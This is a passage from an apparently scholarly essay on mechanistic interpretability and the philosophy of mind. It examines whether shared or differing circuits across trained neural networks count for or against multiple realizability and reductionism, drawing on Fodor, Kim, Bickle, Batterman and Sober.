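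*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different versions of a task can share few connections and can work poorly on one another's version, and takes this as evidence that a model uses several mechanisms for one task. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits in Pythia models that were interchangeable. The search method had picked different members of a set of equivalent circuits. Little overlap is therefore weak evidence of several mechanisms by itself, and it is stronger evidence if each circuit fails on the other version of the task. Even a real difference would concern how one network treats different inputs, which is a weaker claim than Horgan's about a single moment.

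The answer also depends on how finely the network is divided. In five language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers varied little, either between examples of a task or between tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Causal alignment requires a map from network activity to values in the algorithm. In the examples so far, each step of the algorithm corresponds to a group of neurons. But networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers use a computer to search for a suitable map. They usually allow only linear maps, which treat each step of the algorithm as one or more directions in the activity.

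Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this limit, one can map any network perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity, and that the activity can take values that lead to every possible output. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can then recover the inputs from the activity, calculate the algorithm's next step, and convert the result into activity that produces the required output. Because the map itself does the algorithm's calculations, its success is no evidence of how the network computes.

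Experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which cannot do anything useful, and aligned them with an algorithm for predicting "Mary". With flexible maps, accuracy under swaps reached 100 percent.

Philosophers have faced a similar difficulty since the 1960s. Putnam and others proposed that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states. Critics replied that, without further restrictions, far too many systems would then implement far too many computations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that researchers must decide which mappings are admissible. They illustrate the difficulty with two simple programs that take two pairs of inputs and check whether the pairs both match or both differ. One program compares the members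 of each pair and then compares the two results. The other compares only the members of the first pair, and computes the final answer separately from all four inputs. A one-to-one recoding of the intermediate values turns the second program into the first. If such recodings are always admissible, the two programs count as one algorithm.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not arise under it. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular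 or plural.

Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching the question through generalization and prediction. A mapping would then be more credible if it helped predict how the network behaves in new cases. In experiments with Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues needed less complex maps as training progressed, which suggests another check. If a simple map works on a trained network but fails on a random one, its success must reflect something the network learned.

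Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network has a single correct "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behavior in terms of its learned internal structure. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. This standard would exclude many rival explanations that only reproduce the network's output. But the stricter the match, the closer an explanation comes to restating the network's own calculations, and at that level of detail practically no two networks are alike. Comparing networks therefore requires more abstract descriptions, and researchers must again choose how to map those descriptions onto each network.

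### Comparing two networks

Non-unique explanations weaken claims that two networks differ. Suppose a researcher has two exact copies of the "exclusive or" network with 85 perfect circuits, and picks one circuit at random from each. The picks will match once in 85 attempts on average, and the rest of the time the researcher could report a difference between two identical networks. Search methods don't pick at random, but small changes in the data or the method of deletion can change which circuit they find. A fair comparison would have to show that circuits from two networks differ more than circuits from repeated searches of one network, just as comparisons with sparse autoencoders need several autoencoders for each network.

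Claims that two networks share a mechanism face the same problem. If both networks align with one algorithm, each may align equally well with a rival, as the "exclusive or" network did with both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried. With unrestricted maps, a shared alignment is no evidence of a shared mechanism, since a random network would also align. The argument from universality therefore needs evidence that many networks fit one description and that other plausible descriptions fail on those networks under the same restrictions on the map.

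Evidence about which algorithm a network uses is more reliable when rival algorithms predict different results for the same intervention. For example, Model A's failures with a single circle count against the clock algorithm in that network, even if several detailed accounts of its pizza algorithm remain possible.

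## How strongly convergence counts against radical multiple realizability

Separately trained networks share some mechanisms and differ in others. The shared mechanisms count more strongly against radical multiple realizability the more surprising they would be if it were true. Philosophers have disputed a similar inference about brains since the 1990s.

### The argument from neuroscience's success

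Jaegwon Kim suggested in 1992 that comparisons between brains would not work as well as they do if realizers varied radically, and John Bickle argued this more fully in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the brain's reorganization after damage, which defenders of the radical thesis cite as evidence, follows a regular course and relies on mechanisms that many species share.

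In 2003 Bickle extended the argument to molecules. He accepted that whole neural systems differ between species, but pointed out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters have altered a single protein in this chain to produce animals that form short-term memories normally but cannot make them last. Bickle expected more shared mechanisms like this one to be found, because evolution is slow to change the working parts of proteins that many kinds of cell depend on. Ken Aizawa replied in 2007 that the proteins in the chain, and the genetic sequences that code for them, differ between species. Bickle and Aizawa could agree on all of this biology and still disagree about how finely to distinguish realizers.

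Aizawa also rejected the inference from successful methods, which Bechtel and Mundale had based on brain mapping. In a comment on the blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, he wrote that "univocal localization does not entail univocal realization". Two brains could perform a function in the same place by different mechanisms, and a map of locations would not show the difference.

Brain scans may also differ more than the argument assumes. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, points out that researchers usually dismiss differences between people's scans as noise. In one study of twelve people performing tasks such as matching words with pictures, the averaged image left out areas that were clearly active in individual participants.

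She also describes Price and Friston's work on patients who could still perform such tasks at normal levels despite damage to brain areas that are active in healthy people. The patients' scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy group was necessary for the tasks. These patients are better evidence for multiple realization than patients who recover only part of an ability, because their performance gives no sign that the function has changed.

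Figdor's examples weaken Kim and Bickle's argument without overturning it. Averaged scans will show common areas if all brains work alike, but they will also show some if brains work partly alike. Common areas therefore support the first hypothesis over the second only to the extent that they would be less likely if the second were true.

### Agreement as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio makes this comparison exact by dividing the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under another. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

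Suppose a researcher trains four networks from different seeds and finds that they all use the same mechanism. On the first hypothesis, one mechanism dominates and each network has a 0.9 probability of learning it, so the probability that all four learn it is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. On the second hypothesis, there are ten equally likely mechanisms. The first network can use any of them, and each of the other three has a one-in-ten chance of matching it, so the probability of agreement is 0.1³, or 0.001. The agreement is therefore about 656 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second. Someone who had thought the second hypothesis ten times as likely as the first should now think the first about 66 times as likely as the second.

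Now suppose that only three of the four networks agree. The fourth shows that multiple realization occurs, but the probability of exactly one exception is about 0.29 if one mechanism dominates and 0.036 if ten are equally likely, so the result still favors the first hypothesis by a factor of eight. The same set of results can therefore refute the claim that every network uses one mechanism and be good evidence that most of them do.

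Small samples are much less informative about milder forms of diversity. If the alternative is two equally likely mechanisms instead of ten, four matching networks give a ratio of only about 5. Rare mechanisms are also easy to miss. If 5 percent of networks use a second mechanism, a researcher who examines four networks has an 81 percent chance of missing it, and would need to examine 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. Many interpretability studies examine about four seeds, which is enough to make extreme diversity unlikely but not to establish that a mechanism is universal.

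### Shared training conditions

This calculation treats the four networks as independent, but they usually have the same architecture, training data and training method. Suppose there is some chance that these shared conditions force all four networks into one mechanism, even if ten different mechanisms could compute the function. The table shows how quickly this possibility weakens the evidence.

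| Chance that shared conditions force agreement | Probability of agreement if one mechanism dominates | Probability of agreement if ten are equally likely | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.001 | 656 |
| 1% | 0.660 | 0.011 | 60 |
| 10% | 0.690 | 0.101 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.828 | 0.501 | 1.7 |

In the last row, training more networks in the same way would hardly help. Agreement has a probability of at least one half under either hypothesis, so the ratio cannot exceed 2, however many networks agree. A researcher would learn more from a few networks trained on different data, with different architectures or by different methods.

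The possibility is a realistic one, since Bali and colleagues made attention heads considerably more similar across seeds just by changing the optimization method.

Whether the discount applies depends on the conclusion. For the claim that only a few mechanisms can perform the function in any system, including brains and networks trained in other ways, shared conditions are an alternative explanation for the agreement, so the lower ratios apply. The ratio stays at 656 for the narrower claim that networks of this design, trained on these data, nearly always use the same mechanism, because shared conditions would be the reason that claim is true.

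In its first scope, the radical thesis makes the narrower sort of claim, that individuals of one kind have different realizers. But such individuals normally share a great deal. Humans, for example, have similar genes and similar development. If these common causes gave everyone the same neural mechanism for pain, the thesis would be false of humans, even if pain could have had many other mechanisms. Agreement among networks that differ only in their random seeds can therefore be strong evidence against radical variation in those networks but very weak evidence about minds in general.

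Philosophers of biology draw a similar distinction between homologous traits, which are alike because two species inherited them from a common ancestor, and homoplasious traits, which are alike but evolved separately. *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002) objects that Bechtel and Mundale relied on homologous brain structures, when only homoplasious traits can count for or against multiple realizability. Lawrence Shapiro made a related complaint in 2008. He wanted comparisons between different brains that have similar visual abilities.

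The objection is sound when we ask whether different species share a realizer, since a macaque and a human may have similar visual areas just because they are related. It is weaker against evidence about one species, where common ancestry is part of what makes the individuals one kind. Networks that share a design and a dataset are like close relatives. The closest analogue to homoplasy in this literature is the resemblance between high-low frequency detectors in vision networks and neurons in the mouse cortex, and that resemblance is only approximate.

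### The effective number of mechanisms

"Radical" suggests a large amount of variation, so it helps to have a way to measure it. Simply counting mechanisms gives a rare one as much weight as a common one. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the diversity of species in two forests, and one of their solutions is to calculate an effective number. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of networks that use each mechanism, then

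effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...)

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two networks chosen at random use the same mechanism.

| Shares of the mechanisms | Probability that two networks match | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Ten with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 |

If 60 percent of networks used one mechanism and 40 percent used another, that would be a clear case of multiple realization, since almost half of all pairs of networks would differ in mechanism. But with only two mechanisms, the realization would be plural rather than radical. Anyone who examined ten of these networks would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding both mechanisms, and could then study each in detail.

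Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks on modular addition with different seeds, and 127 of them fit the team's explanation completely or with few exceptions. Suppose those 127 share one mechanism and, to make the diversity as large as possible, each of the other 24 has its own. There would then be 25 mechanisms, but the effective number would be only 1.4. This result depends on how the networks are sorted. Sorting them by their exact frequencies would give a much higher effective number, because few networks would match. With a modulus of 59, there are 29 possible frequencies and 23,751 ways to choose four of them.

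The effective number also ignores how different the mechanisms are. Two mechanisms with nothing in common count the same as two that differ in one step. Fodor's examples, wampum and dollar bills, are extremely unlike each other, whereas Horgan's wording suggests realizers that are both unlike each other and numerous. A large effective number would therefore support the radical thesis only if the mechanisms also differed in ways that matter to the function.

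Figdor describes a measure of variety within a single system, which neuroscientists call the order of degeneracy. It is the number of structures that are each sufficient for a function and share no parts. If a brain has two separate networks that can each support reading, reading has second-order degeneracy in that brain. If both networks need the same area, damage to that area would stop the person from reading, so the order is one even though there are two sufficient networks.

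Figdor says researchers can find the order by counting how many areas must be damaged before performance suffers. But the two methods can give different results. If any two of three areas are enough for a function, then any two sufficient pairs share an area, yet it takes damage to two areas to cause a deficit.

Figdor cites genetic experiments on two fruit fly proteins that seem able to compensate for each other, though they have no obvious similarity in structure or function. Flies that lack only one of the proteins develop a nervous system with no gross abnormalities, but flies that lack both have major defects. She does not count duplicates of the same component as multiple realization, and compares them to a pair of kidneys.

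### The bias towards familiar features

Researchers who look only for features they already know can overestimate how similar networks are. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, 100 of which also occur in a second network. Suppose also that shared features tend to be simpler, so researchers can interpret 60 of them but only 90 of the other 900. If they study only the features they can interpret, they will find that 60 out of 150, or 40 percent, recur in the second network, when only 10 percent of all the features do.

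The numbers are again invented, but evidence supports the assumption behind them. Gurnee and colleagues found that the universal neurons in GPT-2 were relatively easy to interpret, and Mahner found the same of the dimensions that recur across vision models. A list of well-understood features is therefore likely to overrepresent universal ones.

This bias affects more claims than shared training conditions do. It weakens even claims about networks trained alike, because it raises doubt about whether the networks really agree. If researchers would report a match half the time even for networks that differ, the ratio falls much as it does in the earlier table. Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing every neuron or head in a model, as Gurnee and colleagues and Bali and colleagues did, or by choosing which features to compare before they know which are easy to understand.

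An unreliable method can also produce the opposite bias, finding differences even between identical networks. Both risks make it important to decide in advance what would count as a match.

### Why hard tasks might leave fewer solutions

Agreement between networks is better evidence about other systems if it comes from the task they perform and not just from how researchers train them. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed a reason to expect the task to produce agreement, which they call the contravariance principle. For networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to be similar. Almost any arrangement of neurons might be able to distinguish a black square from a white one, but far fewer arrangements of the same size could recognize a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

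Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned this idea into theorems. They distinguish two ways the same layer of two networks can align. In weak alignment, a linear transformation converts one network's activity into the other's, as it would for a rotated copy. In strong alignment, the individual neurons match, apart from their order and scale. Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment of every neuron the task uses.

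The proof relies on the bend in each neuron's response where its total input turns from negative to positive. Linear transformations can stretch, combine and rotate activity, but they cannot remove a bend or move it. If the activity in two networks is linearly related both before and after this nonlinear step, their bends must occur in the same places, so the neurons that produce them must match.

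This also means that at least m/d of the neurons in a layer match, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the fewest that a network of the same general design can use there and still perform the task well. For example, if a layer has 100 neurons and the task requires at least 80, at least 80 percent of them match.

The second theorem is that if two networks without redundant neurons are weakly aligned at a late layer, then, apart from rare exceptions, each layer before it must be aligned too. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, a name they take from an earlier study of vision networks that differed only in their seeds. In that study, the networks' representations became less similar after each nonlinear step and more similar again after the next linear one.

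If these theorems applied to real brains and networks, they would be a serious problem for the radical thesis, because vision and language are hard tasks. But the theorems' conditions are demanding. Trained networks often contain redundant neurons, and nobody has measured how many neurons a real task requires. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that it often requires a moderate or high share of each layer. Exceptions to the theorems are rare among all possible settings of the weights, but training does not sample those settings at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would tend to produce the exceptions, and leave this question for later work.

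The link between difficulty and agreement is also somewhat circular, because in the theorems a hard task is by definition one that forces a layer to use many neurons. To test the principle, researchers would need other measures of difficulty, which Yamins and Nayebi call for.

The evidence from GPT-2 suggests that the conditions often fail. Predicting text is a hard task, and under the theory, individual neurons should match in a transformer's MLP layers. Gurnee and colleagues examined those layers and found that only 1 to 4 percent of neurons were universal across models trained from different seeds. Their threshold was strict, but this is still far from near-complete agreement. Either the models were not closely aligned, or many of their neurons were redundant.

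Much of the clearest evidence of divergence comes from small networks trained on very easy tasks, such as modular addition and exclusive or. If the principle is right and easier tasks have more solutions, this evidence may overstate how much systems that do harder tasks vary.

### Functions that constrain their realizers

Rosa Cao makes a related argument about brains in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She thinks Putnam's claim that some mental state has different realizers in different creatures is much less likely to be true than it seemed, because a function limits what can perform it. Philosophers usually imagine functions with a single purpose, such as pulling corks, which many devices can serve, but the functions of brain cells are more complicated. Neurons send electrical pulses and also respond to diffusing gases and to chemicals released by neighboring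 cells that are not neurons. The molecule ATP supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. A replacement part would have to reproduce all the effects that matter, at the right speed, and perhaps few materials could.

Cao limits this argument to the whole range of states that make up an animal's mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization for very specific abilities in restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there. She mentions neural networks for vision, hearing and language both as examples of how tasks constrain plausible designs and as relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow abilities. The same networks can therefore count as evidence for or against multiple realizability, as can the resemblance between vision networks and mouse neurons.

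Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, holds that general constraints on how cognitive systems evolve are compatible with multiple realization. He uses research on early vision in different species to argue that diverse physical mechanisms can converge on common functional properties at several levels. If so, strong pressure from a task might make systems alike in what their parts do and still leave room for variety in how the parts do it.

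Convergence on modular addition has a more specific explanation. A network's margin is how far the right answer's logit exceeds the highest logit of any wrong answer. After a network has learned every training pair, it can still reduce its training loss by widening this margin. Enlarging the weights would widen it, but weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favors solutions that achieve a wide margin with small weights. In 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that, in simplified networks, the solutions with the largest margin for the size of their weights use Fourier features, the waves that place numbers on circles.

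On this account, circles recur because they are efficient. Addition doesn't require them, since a network that memorized every answer would also be correct. The explanation therefore depends on training as well as the task, and it gives no reason to expect circles in a system under no pressure to keep its weights small. Efficiency also doesn't explain every outcome, since the permutation networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained often learned a less efficient representation than they could have.

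### Solution degeneracy in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks provide a more direct test of these ideas. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself at each step, so it can remember earlier inputs. Neuroscientists often train such networks on simple versions of laboratory tasks and use them as models of brain circuits. They describe a network's mechanism in terms of its dynamics, or how its activity changes over time. For example, a network might remember an item by settling into a stable pattern of activity, called a fixed point, and staying there until it has to respond.

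In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared large populations of recurrent networks with different architectures. The geometry of the networks' activity varied considerably, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same. Networks that scored as different on a similarity measure could therefore solve the task by the same mechanism.

In 2025, Ann Huang and colleagues studied variation between seeds, which they called solution degeneracy. Yamins and Nayebi report that in this study harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across seeds but made the weights more different. Contravariance predicts the greater similarity in dynamics. Yamins and Nayebi explain the greater difference in weights by noting that many sets of weights can produce the same dynamics, since a network can renumber its neurons, rescale them or include some that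 it does not need. The evidence counts against radical variation in dynamics, but only for those who accept that different weights do not make a different realizer.

Other experiments have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to several tasks. All the networks gave the same outputs in training, and the paper compares this to multiple realizability. The researchers could sort the networks into a handful of types after simplifying their dynamics. This is the clearest evidence so far that the seed alone can change the kind of mechanism. It is also evidence that the variety is limited, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of types. The networks might respond differently to inputs outside the training task, so some of them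 may not share a function in the fullest sense.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports partial convergence among networks trained to produce rhythms of different speeds. The same task and training objective led to several distinct internal structures, but in most training runs the group of neurons behind the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others. The paper also cites 2024 work on a single working-memory task, in which some networks stored information in how strongly their neurons fired and others in the timing of their activity relative to a rhythm, depending on their initial weights and training settings.

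Even when ordinary training always leads to one solution, others may exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) searched for them. After training one network, the researchers trained a second with a penalty for any activity that a linear calculation could predict from the first network's activity. They penalized a third for resembling either of the first two, and so on. The later networks still performed the tasks, but they kept information in patterns of activity that continued to change, whereas standard solutions keep it in fixed points or in patterns that change very slowly. Some of the alternatives outperformed standard networks under conditions harder than those in training.

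Agreement between ordinary networks is weak evidence about which mechanisms are possible, because training may favor simple solutions and never reach the rest. In these tasks, the alternatives were no worse, and a sensible method could have selected them. The tasks are therefore multiply realizable, even if ordinary training rarely produces different mechanisms.

### Language models trained from different seeds

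Most of the recurrent networks in these studies perform simplified tasks, so language models are a useful comparison. Bali and colleagues found that language models' attention heads match less well across seeds in the middle layers than in the first. Few of the models' individual neurons match at all. Comparisons of whole layers show more convergence. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study of several dozen language models, in which layers at the same relative depth tended to represent similar relations between inputs, even when the models had different numbers of layers.

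The contravariance principle compares tasks for networks of a fixed size, so the unstable middle layers don't clearly count against it, even though language is about as hard a task as researchers give to networks. A deeper model can divide up the same work in more ways, so making a model larger can add solutions even as a harder task removes them. To test the principle in language models, researchers would have to keep the size fixed, vary the difficulty of the text and train models from many seeds at each level. If agreement between models rose with difficulty under several training methods, it would be much harder to attribute to the training procedure alone.

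## What convergence implies for reduction and autonomy

Whether convergence between networks supports reduction depends on the level at which the networks agree. Four vision networks share both high-low frequency detectors and the circuit that computes them. Language models share induction heads, but the circuits that implement them can differ. Clock and pizza networks, if training really produces both, compute the same answers with different algorithms. Several philosophical accounts of reduction allow for varied realizers, so even the least convergent of these cases does not automatically favor Fodor.

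### Same features and same circuits

If every vision network of some type detects high-low frequency boundaries with the same circuit, a simple bridge law can state that a network of that type has the high-low frequency feature if and only if it has that circuit. Fodor's objection to bridge laws that list many different realizers would not apply to this one.

Fodor could accept universality and still deny that a science of networks reduces to anything. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) required a bridge law for every term in the higher-level science's laws, so a few successes with well-chosen features would fall far short. He also noted that a reduction can pass through intermediate sciences, as when psychology reduces to physics through neurology and biochemistry. Network behavior might similarly reduce to circuits, and circuits to weights. Shared circuits help only with the first step,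 because the same circuit has different weights in networks trained from practically any two seeds.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asked for less. On his account, a mental state M needs a physical correlate P only within a structure type T:

for every system of type T, the system is in M if and only if it is in P

Each such correlation would support a local reduction. According to Endicott's *Species-Specific Properties*, this strategy is appealing because creatures with other nervous systems are irrelevant if the target is human pain instead of pain in general.

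Kim insisted on "if and only if" because an engineer who builds a system with certain psychological states has to control when each state occurs and when it does not, which takes a physical condition that is both sufficient and necessary in that system. Researchers who try to switch off a behavior in a language model need the same kind of condition. GPT-2's name movers are sufficient to copy a name to the output, but they are not necessary, because the backups copy it when the name movers are removed. Kim allowed for such cases by letting the physical condition P be a disjunction, "this mechanism or that one", inside a single system. This keeps the law true, but it brings back the disjunction that local reduction seemed to avoid.

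Another problem is how narrow a structure type can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radical multiple realizability seems to force reductions into ever smaller domains, in the extreme case one individual at one time, which is hard to reconcile with the generality of science. The table shows the choices for modular addition.

| Structure type | Do its members share a mechanism? |
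|---|---|
| Anything that adds correctly | No. The type includes pocket calculators and networks that memorize every answer |
| Small networks that learn to generalize | Partly. Many place the numbers on circles, but their later steps differ |
| One-layer transformers with constant attention and a modulus of 59 | Mostly. One explanation fits 127 of 151 trained networks completely or with few exceptions |
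| A single trained network | Yes, trivially, but a law about it covers only that network and its copies |

"Networks of this architecture trained on this data" corresponds to the third row and is a respectable type for two reasons. Engineers fix the architecture and the data before training starts, so nobody has defined the type to fit the mechanism. The number of seeds is also unlimited, so a law about the type yields predictions about any number of networks that nobody has trained yet.

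The description probably also needs to include the optimization method, since Bali and colleagues found that it changes how similar attention heads are across seeds. Each added condition narrows the type. The narrowed type can still support a science of one design, much as biologists can learn a great deal from one inbred strain of mouse, but it is too narrow for a science of addition or of vision. Studying each design separately would also miss the most interesting fact, which is that circles appear in so many of them.

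A local reduction for a single network, the case in the last row, is more useful than one for a single brain would be, because a trained network can run as many exact copies and a reduction for one set of weights holds for all of them. It has practical value even if it has little theoretical interest.

Polger and Shapiro's modest identity theory does not require reducing everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept in their 2016 book that multiple realization sometimes occurs, and ask whether the best overall model of psychological and neural processes makes "substantial and important use of identities". Ronald Endicott complained in 2017 that the book contained few, if any, explicit identities. Interpretability research can supply some. One candidate is that being a high-low frequency detector, in the vision networks studied so far, just is combining a high-frequency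 component on one side of the window with a low-frequency component on the other. This claim is explicit, and researchers can check it against the weights. But the identity is between two descriptions of a network, and its bearing on minds is a separate question.

William Bechtel and Robert McCauley proposed in 1999 that scientists usually adopt identity claims at the start of an investigation, as guesses that direct the research, rather than as conclusions at the end. Interpretability researchers often use universality this way. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the field's main assumptions. The researchers who found two components behind one network's high-low frequency detectors looked for the same two in other networks, a test that the assumption could have failed. Only tests of this kind can support such an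 assumption, so its popularity among researchers is not evidence that it is true.

### Same features from different weights

In physics, "universality" refers to something that interpretability researchers would call a mixture of convergence and divergence: systems with different microscopic parts behave alike on a large scale. A fluid near its critical point is a standard example. At low temperatures a liquid is much denser than its vapor, but as the temperature T approaches a critical value T꜀, the difference shrinks to nothing. Close to that point,

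density difference ∝ (T꜀ − T)^β, with β ≈ 0.33

Halving the distance to the critical temperature therefore reduces the density difference by about 20 percent. Physicists find the same exponent in fluids made of quite different molecules and in certain magnets, where the shrinking quantity is the magnetization.

In 2000, the philosopher Robert Batterman argued that multiple realizability is best understood as universality in this sense. Fodor had found it mysterious that wildly different mechanisms could give rise to one regularity in psychology or economics. Batterman answered that physicists already explain regularities of this sort, using a method called the renormalization group. In outline, it works as follows:

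1. Group neighboring particles into blocks, and treat each block as a single unit.
2. Calculate how strongly the blocks affect one another, and rescale the description so that it has the same form as the original.
3. Repeat. Most microscopic details get weaker in every round, while a few get stronger.

A detail that loses half its strength in each round has less than a thousandth of its original strength after ten rounds. Systems that end up with the same description after many rounds have the same exponents, and physicists say they belong to the same universality class. The few details that survive, such as the number of spatial dimensions, determine which class a system belongs to. In a two-dimensional version of the same kind of magnet, for example, the exponent is 1/8.

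This method explains multiple realization by showing which differences don't matter. The physicist derives from the microscopic theory that large-scale behavior is insensitive to most microscopic facts. Someone who studies only the large-scale behavior can then safely ignore those facts, but the justification for ignoring them comes from the microscopic theory.

Two networks that start from different random weights finish training with different weights, yet both form curve detectors or induction heads. If their trained weights were identical, the shared features would need no separate explanation. Convergence on features is therefore noteworthy partly because the underlying weights differ, so a defender of multiple realizability can cite the same experiments as a defender of universality.

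Small pieces of a Batterman-style explanation exist for networks. Researchers used 19 changing quantities to describe a minimal transformer, and 16 of them had no part in forming the induction head. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum that doubles the angle comes out nearly the same whatever the neurons' offsets, provided they are spread fairly evenly. These are separate results about tiny networks, and there is not yet an equivalent of the renormalization group for trained networks in general. The analogy is also loose because details fade in a fluid due to its enormous number of molecules, while a layer of a few hundred neurons leaves visible errors of several percent.

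Universality of this sort probably fails Polger and Shapiro's test for multiple realization, which requires the differences between two realizers to contribute to the sameness of the function. The renormalization group shows that the differences between two fluids contribute nothing, so the fluids are more like two corkscrews of different colors. The same goes for two networks whose weights differ only in ways that leave the circuit unchanged. Batterman's account explains how systems with very different microscopic details can share a feature, but a critic can reply that all this variety is one realizer described in too much detail.

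John Bickle used temperature to argue that such variety, even where it exists, does not prevent reduction. The temperature of a gas depends on the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and indefinitely many arrangements of the molecules give the same average. Three molecules with energies of 1, 2 and 3 have an average of 2. If they collide and their energies become 0, 1 and 5, the average is still 2. The same gas therefore realizes its temperature in a new way from moment to moment, just as the radical thesis says a brain might realize a mental state. Yet physicists and philosophers treat temperature as a textbook case of reduction.

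This reduction works because of a formula. Physicists can calculate the average from any arrangement of molecules, and it picks out exactly the arrangements that have the right temperature. The sum over neurons that doubles the angle in a pizza network is similar, since it gives one result for many sets of offsets. Where such a formula exists, realizers could change all the time, a possibility Horgan raises, without damaging reduction. Fodor suspected that looser accounts of reduction would share the defects of the classical one, but he said in *Special Sciences* that he would not try to prove it.

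Patricia Churchland proposed in 1986 that neuroscientists would build their own functional theories at a level between the physiology of single neurons and the psychology of whole persons. Even brains with vastly different microstructures might share a functional property at that level, and psychology could reduce to it. Features and circuits fit her description almost exactly. They are more abstract than weights and more specific than behavior, and researchers discover them by studying the network's parts.

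Churchland's proposal allows a reduction only if the higher-level theory applies no more widely than its counterpart at the intermediate level. Results on modular addition show how easily a reduction could fail this condition. A theory of networks that place numbers on circles cannot reduce a theory of everything that adds, because networks that memorize the answers also add. It might reduce a theory of how small networks learn to generalize, if circles turn out to be common enough. McGrath and Russin's complaint about functionally defined brain areas also applies here, since a circuit is a functional kind that silicon or tissue could realize. Her proposal therefore moves the point of agreement down a level but does not reach the physical states Putnam was talking about.

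### Same features from different circuits

The previous-token and pointer circuits for induction differ in both their weights and the information they move, and no average or sum combines them into a single quantity.

Fodor would say that "previous-token circuit or pointer circuit" is a disjunction and therefore cannot appear in a law. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, questions why it cannot. His reconstruction of the argument, applied to induction, runs as follows:

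1. If a model has the previous-token circuit, it continues repeated text.
2. If a model has the pointer circuit, it continues repeated text.
3. So if a model has either circuit, it continues repeated text.
4. A model has induction heads if and only if it has one of these circuits.
5. So models with induction heads continue repeated text.

The conclusion follows from the premises, which explain why it is true. Sober sees no reason to reject the explanation merely because it contains the word "or". The law that water boils above 100°C at a certain pressure also amounts to a disjunction, since it covers 101°C, 102°C and so on. One could object that boiling is the same process at all these temperatures, while Fodor's realizers work in different ways. Sober grants the difference but does not see why it should disqualify a law.

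Induction is an easier case for reduction than Fodor's examples. It has few known realizers, and in both circuits the final head attends to the right token and copies it, whereas wampum and signed checks have almost nothing physical in common. Premise 4 is the weak point, because researchers may find further circuits. Sober answers this kind of worry by arguing that an incomplete list reflects current knowledge and doesn't show that reduction is impossible in principle.

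Kim's objection comes from the opposite direction. He thought that if realizers really differ so much, the higher-level kind is also in doubt. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have taken millions of green samples as evidence that all jade is green, but every sample turns out to have been jadeite. The samples would then be no evidence about the color of nephrite. Because observations of one mineral do not support conclusions about the other, Kim concluded that jade is not a scientific kind. He thought the same might be true of pain. Evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious would give no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work differently.

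Research on induction heads has come close to Kim's jade example, in which all the samples are jadeite and so are weak evidence about nephrite. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, but none of the models they trained could use the pointer circuit. Their evidence is strong for models with the previous-token circuit, but by itself it gives little reason to expect pointer circuits to form abruptly.

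He concluded that multiply realized kinds split into narrower ones, and that scientific psychology gives way to a separate theory for each structure type. Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett call this practice "eliminate-and-split", and argue that scientists sometimes keep the broader kind despite its several realizers. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, also denies that multiple realizability disqualifies a kind from science. The case of induction suggests a compromise. Generalizations about what the heads do with repeated text hold for both circuits, so "induction head" is a useful kind for predicting behavior. But researchers would do better to split it if they want to predict when the heads form or which deletions will disable them.

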